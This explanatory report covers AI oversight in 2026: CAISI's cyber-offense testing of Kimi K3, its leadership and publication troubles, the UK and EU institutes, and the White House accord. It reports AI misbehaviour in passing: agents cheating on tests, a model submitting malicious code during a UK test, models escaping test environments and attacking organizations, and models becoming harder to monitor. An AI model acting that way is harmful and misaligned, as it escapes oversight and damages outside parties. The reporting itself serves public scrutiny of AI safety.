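- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far it gets toward a working attack. The most severe result is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the most capable models managed it in 20 of 41 cases on average.
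- **The Last Ones** is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. For the comparison, the institutes switched off the safeguards on the closed American models. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had deliberately left open. The result therefore shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once it is inside them, but not how it would do against a well-run bank.

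Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the institutes published their assessment a week later. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 22 days after its release. The public could already use both models when they were tested. An agreement with a developer lets CAISI test a model before release, while the developer can still repair a safeguard or postpone the launch.

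Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. Agents also sometimes cheat on standardized tests to get a higher score, and CAISI has published research on this.

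### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI draws on specialists elsewhere in the government through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency body that it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024, following a national security memorandum from President Biden. The other founding members were:

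- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Some participants are working scientists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, said its representatives would include Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024).

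The members lend CAISI their experts and equipment, help design tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests of a developer's model and give feedback through the task force. The task force also passes findings to national security agencies to use in their work. A developer that gives CAISI a model can expect people from several departments to learn how the model performed.

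As NIST describes its powers, TRAINS can only advise. Its members can agree on how to test a model and whom to tell about the results, but they cannot approve or delay its release or require the developer to reply. The only member with a formal power over models is the NSA, whose director designates covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409.

TRAINS overlaps considerably with the review under that order. The NSA and CISA, which help lead the new review, had belonged to TRAINS since 2024. Hindustan Times reported that some administration officials were upset with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

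### CAISI's troubles in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but he was out after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department said it had decided on a different course. Mitchell's sources said the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding.

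Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported in November that the center still had none.

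Between the two departures, officials restricted what CAISI could say publicly. In June, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the executive order. White House officials had also told it to remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. A White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together.

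Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the changes of director.

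By then CAISI had resumed some publishing. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17 and the assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which it had previously reported on, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". In November, the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

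Both July assessments covered Chinese models. Officials may have been happy to publicize the weaknesses of foreign products but wanted to protect American companies from embarrassment. There are also security reasons for secrecy, as with the unpublished framework, especially when CAISI tests a model before release and without safeguards. Those reasons are weaker for models already on sale, since CAISI could report whether their safeguards work without including the dangerous details.

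On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal and that CAISSI staff had only recently been asked to follow it.

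### Independence and influence

Critics of the new arrangement worry that the White House could politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. This would be especially damaging because the center has no legal powers, so people will act on its findings only if they trust them. The halt to publication makes the problem worse, because if the White House told the center's staff to soften a report that a model was dangerous, outsiders would have nothing to compare the softened version with.

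CAISI was never fully independent. NIST lists among the center's aims both securing American AI and supporting its adoption at home and abroad. A harsh report on an American model would serve security but somewhat hinder adoption. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department exists to promote economic growth, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

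Supporters of the move reply that working near the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable episode in June supports their argument about prominence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people with access to Trump, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent. If the White House decides what happens to a model, testers who report there have a better chance of being heard than those who report through NIST.

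There is less evidence about CAISI's funding. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November. Keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department has not protected it either, because the White House could remove Burns and stop the reports while the center still formally answered to Lutnick. No law fixed CAISI's duties or limited the grounds for dismissing its director. Some bills in Congress would write the center into law.

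### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce the government created in 2023, and it took the name AI Safety Institute later that year. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it too answers to a minister. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), from the trade association ADS, explains that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including crime.

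UK AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at major AI companies. Its advisory board includes national security figures and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and assessments of particular models.

Estimates of the gap between the two institutes' budgets differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By either estimate, Britain spends several times as much, even though the companies whose models it most needs to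 test are mainly American. The British institute also has more than three times the staff. CAISI's advantage is the quality of its staff, whom many observers rank among Washington's best technical talent. They include Paul Christiano, formerly the head of model alignment at OpenAI.

The British institute has no direct regulatory powers and, like CAISI, needs developers to cooperate, but Transformer judges it more influential in its own government than CAISI is in the US government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. These ties support the view of the American officials who say that being close to the center of power helps a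 testing body. However, the British institute gained that access while keeping its own leadership, staff and publications, whereas CAISI's White House ties came with the loss of a director and a halt to its reports.

Britain's arrangement has its own potential conflict of interest. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, and Microsoft also promised support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money pays for research, not for tests of either company's products. But the institute needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's unreleased models, and relying on OpenAI for part of the project's funding gives it another reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

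Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a British test in which it had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute published an investigation in October and said no harm had resulted. A reviewer that asks for models without their usual safeguards therefore needs its own precautions, such as an isolated network and someone who can stop a test quickly.

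### What the findings have changed

When companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that British findings reach developers, though a developer may list a vulnerability without having fixed it. It is weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, because CAISI shares its results confidentially and companies may choose not to mention them.

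CAISI's best-known finding, its praise for both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, did not lead to a change in the model. If Anthropic's account of that praise is right, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of a model whose original safeguards impressed its own testers. Amazon, not CAISI, found the problem that led to the new filter, which sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to SecurityBrief.

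CAISI had a clearer role in the release of GPT-5.6. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model before a broad launch because its capabilities were similar to those of Mythos. After the limited release in June, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 9, about two weeks later, OpenAI released the model to the public.

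A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved OpenAI's launch. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right that the law requires no permission, but OpenAI waited for further tests even though it had said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach. CAISI's testing affected the launch date because the commerce secretary wanted the testing done first.

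## The White House task force and its accord with AI companies

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that advises him on AI risks and how the federal government should respond. Five days earlier, he and executives from six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to check their own models and bring in outside auditors. Neither the task force nor the accord gave the government a new power to examine models, and neither replaced the pre-release review under Executive Order 14409.

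### A temporary group of officials

Trump had promised an "AI Force" in September, in a post that called fears about superintelligence a hoax. He compared the proposed force to the Space Force, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. But Congress created the Space Force by statute, and the new group has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

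A presidential announcement and a charter established the task force. According to the announcement, posted on Truth Social, the group would report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The announcement set no timeline and did not indicate what authority the group would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a Wall Street Journal report on the charter, which directs the group to review AI risks and how the government now learns of hacks and breaches. The group is then to recommend improvements that agencies could make under existing law. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of risk.

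A working group in the strict sense is a temporary body that completes a set task, reports and disbands. The task force mostly fits this definition because it has 120 days to write a report and its members are mainly officials with other jobs. But its charter lets the White House extend its term or transfer its functions to an agency.

The report's due date depends on when the 120 days began. Counting from Trump's announcement gives February 1, 2027. But the White House said the group was formally established for 120 days at its first meeting, on October 15, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. That gives February 12, which is probably the better date because it is based on the group's formal establishment.

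Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the group. Each of his three vice chairs runs a committee:

- **Reporting and response:** Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering
- **Critical infrastructure:** Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management
- **Law enforcement and responsibility:** Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)

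Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also lead a working group on the accord. The other members include Wiles, Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders.

The task force can only advise, but companies have reason to take its requests more seriously than its charter would suggest, because its members keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies that deceive consumers, and Hegseth's department had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

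### The task force's three jobs

The task force's first job is to write a report on the risks of AI and what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Clayton has said the group will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, NDTV reported. The report therefore seems unlikely to recommend a licensing system.

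The task force also helps carry out the accord. In early October, the White House had released nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the companies' promises. By mid-October the task force had the working group under Clayton and Cairncross, and on December 3 its members met with the companies and agreed on dates for several of the promised steps.

Michael's committee has the third job, developing ways for AI developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In June the government heard about the Fable 5 bypass from Amazon's chief executive. A regular channel could get such reports to people able to assess them before anyone demanded a shutdown. But the task force cannot make a company report anything, and a company might hesitate to disclose a jailbreak after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

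None of these jobs requires the task force to review a model. The advisory report concerns AI in general, companies and their auditors do the checking under the accord, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. An incident report could prompt CAISI or the NSA, rather than the task force, to test a particular model. Kupor said the task force was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If the task force recommended such checks and an agency adopted them, the government might examine models more directly.

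### The risk report from the president's science advisers

At its first meeting, the task force decided to commission a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside advisers. Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST, leads the study, which will examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", among other concerns. He would have to finish it before February for it to be of much use to the task force.

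The White House's account of the meeting, as NDTV relayed it, did not explain why the task force chose PCAST. One likely reason is that the council already existed, so nobody had to set up a new committee. Trump had established it through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The council can also have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), so the task force could get outside advice without letting outsiders vote on its own recommendations. Letting them vote would have brought the task force under FACA.

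FACA's rules on open meetings and records probably apply to PCAST, which has outside members, but not to the task force as long as Sacks and Rice have no vote. The public may therefore see much of PCAST's assessment of the risks but little of the task force's debate about how to respond.

FACA would also require a response to Congress within a year of a public PCAST report, but nobody has to respond to the task force's own report. If PCAST published its report in February 2027, the response would be due in February 2028.

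The officials keep control of the outcome, since they commissioned the study and can ignore its findings. Sacks has unusual influence for an outsider because he leads the study and takes part in the group that will receive it. Before he was asked to study "control and accountability", he had publicly answered much of the question. He told CBS News in September that fears about AI's threat to humanity were overblown and "becoming a panic", although he also said that caution was warranted. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he put the responsibility for safety "first and foremost" on the companies.

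PCAST's membership raises a similar problem. Of the first 13 members Trump named, 12 were company founders, executives or investors, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. The exception was John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia later signed the accord, and another member, Sergey Brin, co-founded Google. They know a great deal about building AI systems and the chips that run them, but they have a financial interest in what PCAST concludes about the risks. FedScoop described none of the 13 as a specialist in biosecurity.

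### What the companies promised

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord at the White House on September 29. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

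The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits. On December 3, they agreed with the task force on when parts of each layer should be in place, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | Promise in the accord | Milestone agreed on December 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment | Announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
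| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

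The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Executive Order 14409 has a cyber-only benchmark and a 30-day access window. The accord goes further by covering more kinds of risk and by applying during training, when a model might already escape its developer's control.

The milestones allow companies to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check. The White House called them "minimum internal standards", which could mean one set for all six companies or a different set for each. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord does not specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. If each company uses its own method, auditors' findings will be hard to compare.

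### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the results

The companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accord does not define who qualifies as independent or give the government a right to select or approve auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to be too critical. Company-paid inspection can still work, and the government relies on it in aviation, but there the Federal Aviation Administration supervises the inspectors.

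An auditor may also learn less about a model than a government tester would. Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An auditor could do this by confirming that the company runs its hacking tests on every model and acts on the results, without running the tests itself. The December statement describes the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", without explaining what that involves.

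The results go to the independent board committee. The accord does not require the company to publish them, and it sets no reporting requirements for the auditor. Kupor suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The accord does not give officials that ability.

The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem, beyond making sure the company fixes it. The committee could let a launch go ahead while engineers worked on it. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that oversees him.

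The accord imposes no penalty on a company that breaks its promises, and no agency is responsible for supervising compliance. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any AI wrongdoing, but they would need to show that a company had broken an existing law. The FTC might have a case against a company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place, but it would find it much harder to act against one that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord does not define an adequate audit.

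### The case for and against a voluntary accord

Supporters can point to how quickly the companies agreed. The White House got six competitors to accept the same four layers in one day and had dates for them about two months later. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains similar requirements. Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). National Law Review argues that a general promise to have effective controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules because the technology changes so fast.

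The accord could also lead to legislation. Its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If the companies shared the information, Congress would by then have some evidence of which audits found problems and how much the audits cost. States have already begun to legislate. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with an Illinois law requiring safety audits and new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

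The main objection is that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. If an auditor found a serious flaw a week before a launch, and a competitor was about to release a similar model, the company could lose many customers by delaying. The accord sets no legal penalty for ignoring the auditor, and the public might never learn that the company had done so. Crowell & Moring also warns that the companies' meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, so the companies may be wary of any agreement that slows them all down.

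President Biden's voluntary commitments, which companies began signing in 2023, give some evidence for both sides. MIT Technology Review found a year later that companies had made progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity but had more to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. It was unclear how much of this progress the commitments had caused. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes.

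The companies did best on work they already had commercial reasons to do and less well on letting outsiders see the results. Under the new accord, developers agree to be only a little more open. Many already had internal safety teams before they signed it, so the external audits are its most important addition, but their independence depends heavily on rules that nobody has written.

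## The European Union's AI Office and its panel of scientists

The European Union's AI Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, binding powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents, test models, impose fines and order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. CAISI and the British institute have no comparable powers. The power to block a model is the highest of the five levels of authority, but because developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, the Commission can usually block one only after people have started using it.

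### The four bodies

The AI Office does the daily work on general-purpose models. The Commission created it in a January 2024 decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions, which describe the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treat any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office is therefore part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The commissioner responsible for it is Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president whose portfolio covers technology and security.

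Three other bodies advise the Office:

| Body | Who sits on it | Who chooses them | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Commission staff | The Commission | Investigates developers and prepares the Commission's binding decisions |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | The member states | Advises the Commission and national governments |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission | Advises the Office and can send it a formal alert |
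| Advisory forum | People from companies, universities and civil society, plus several EU agencies and standards bodies | The Commission, except for the permanent members | Advises on a wider range of issues, including technical standards |

National governments have a say in the Office's work through the AI Board, but they cannot veto its decisions. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and inform it before acting on an alert. The Office also acts as the Board's secretariat, and the EU's data protection supervisor, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend as observers, according to tportal's *Odbor za umjetnu inteligenciju započeo s radom na prihvaćanju AI-ja u Uniji*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Board endorsed rules under which it will elect a chair for two years.

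The advisory forum is the only one of the four with seats for industry. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists small companies and startups among its members, and the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies among its permanent participants. In November the members elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company. Because companies sit on the forum but not on the scientific panel, the Commission can hear from developers without giving them a vote on whether a model is dangerous.

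### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This range is much broader than the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409.

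Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learned from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Halving the training text would reduce the total to 6 × 10^24, below the threshold.

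A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

The threshold is public, unlike the classified American one, and a developer can estimate before training where its model will fall relative to it. But the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A small model that learns from a larger model's outputs can acquire some of the larger model's abilities with far less training.

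The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold as technology advances.

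### Choosing the scientists

Article 68 of the Act required the European Commission to set up the scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The panel may have at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them through an open call. It asked for applicants with a PhD or equivalent experience in fields such as model evaluation or cybersecurity. Members recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints them.

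Each EU state, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three members on the panel if it has qualified applicants. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had pressed for the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a specialist in advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use the exception that lets it skip a country when it needs particular expertise.

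The European Commission appointed the 60-member panel in June 2026. Every EU state has at least one member, and 49 members are nationals of the favored countries, one more than the minimum. Even with these quotas, the panel includes well-known specialists such as Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the British institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI testing organization Apollo Research. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

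Panel members must be independent of AI developers throughout their terms. They may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their judgment. They must also declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that might appear to compromise them, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Outside testers often need an agreement with a developer to examine an unreleased model, so applying the contract rule strictly would exclude some of the people with the most direct experience of frontier models.

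The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The AI Office and the Commission's research center run its secretariat, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission can also dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. Although the panel is supposed to alert the AI Office, one of its members, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

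### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel needs only reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model.

If several panel members suspect that a newly released model can break into the control systems of European power grids, they can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission. They would work without pay, because the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. If at least three members want a hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair may ask the secretariat to organize one.

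The panel cannot directly demand the developer's own test results. To request them, a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members if all seats are filled. The rapporteur then has to show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents. The Office has two weeks to process the request and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer.

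Only the rapporteur and, normally, two contributors may read what the developer sends. This protects trade secrets but makes an alert harder to adopt, because a majority of all 60 members must vote for it. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed might have to come from members who were not allowed to see some of the evidence.

An alert from the panel must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks to process it once it is complete. The Office can ask for more information, but must then either use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, and the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

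The Commission must consider an alert and make a decision within two weeks, but it does not have to investigate. Recital 163, one of the Act's explanatory notes, states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The article prevails because recitals do not create obligations. The implementing regulation requires the Office to explain a refusal to request documents, but does not expressly require it to explain why it closed an alert. The deadline gives alerts slightly more weight than ordinary advice, but the panel might never learn why the Commission rejected an alert.

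### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission can use the following powers with or without an alert. It will usually begin by requesting information under Article 91. The request can cover the documents the Act requires a developer to keep and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

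Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. These experts may be members of the scientific panel, but the Commission has to take them off any panel task that the testing would compromise. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

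If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The developer may offer its own remedies, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer intentionally or negligently breached one of the Act's main duties, gave a false answer, refused to provide access or failed to carry out a required measure. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The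 EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance in another way.

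### What the digital omnibus changed

A package of amendments called the digital omnibus took effect six days before enforcement began. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring and medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. The site euaiact.com's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it did not roll back any rule already in force, so developers of general-purpose models kept their existing duties.

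The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and put it in charge of supervising AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement, border management and the courts. A chatbot and the model behind it will now often have the same supervisor, which should prevent national authorities from reaching conflicting conclusions. However, frontier model reviews will have to compete for resources with the supervision of more consumer products.

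### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this set went to leading developers, but she did not name them at the time. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

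In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had attacked three organizations during testing. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

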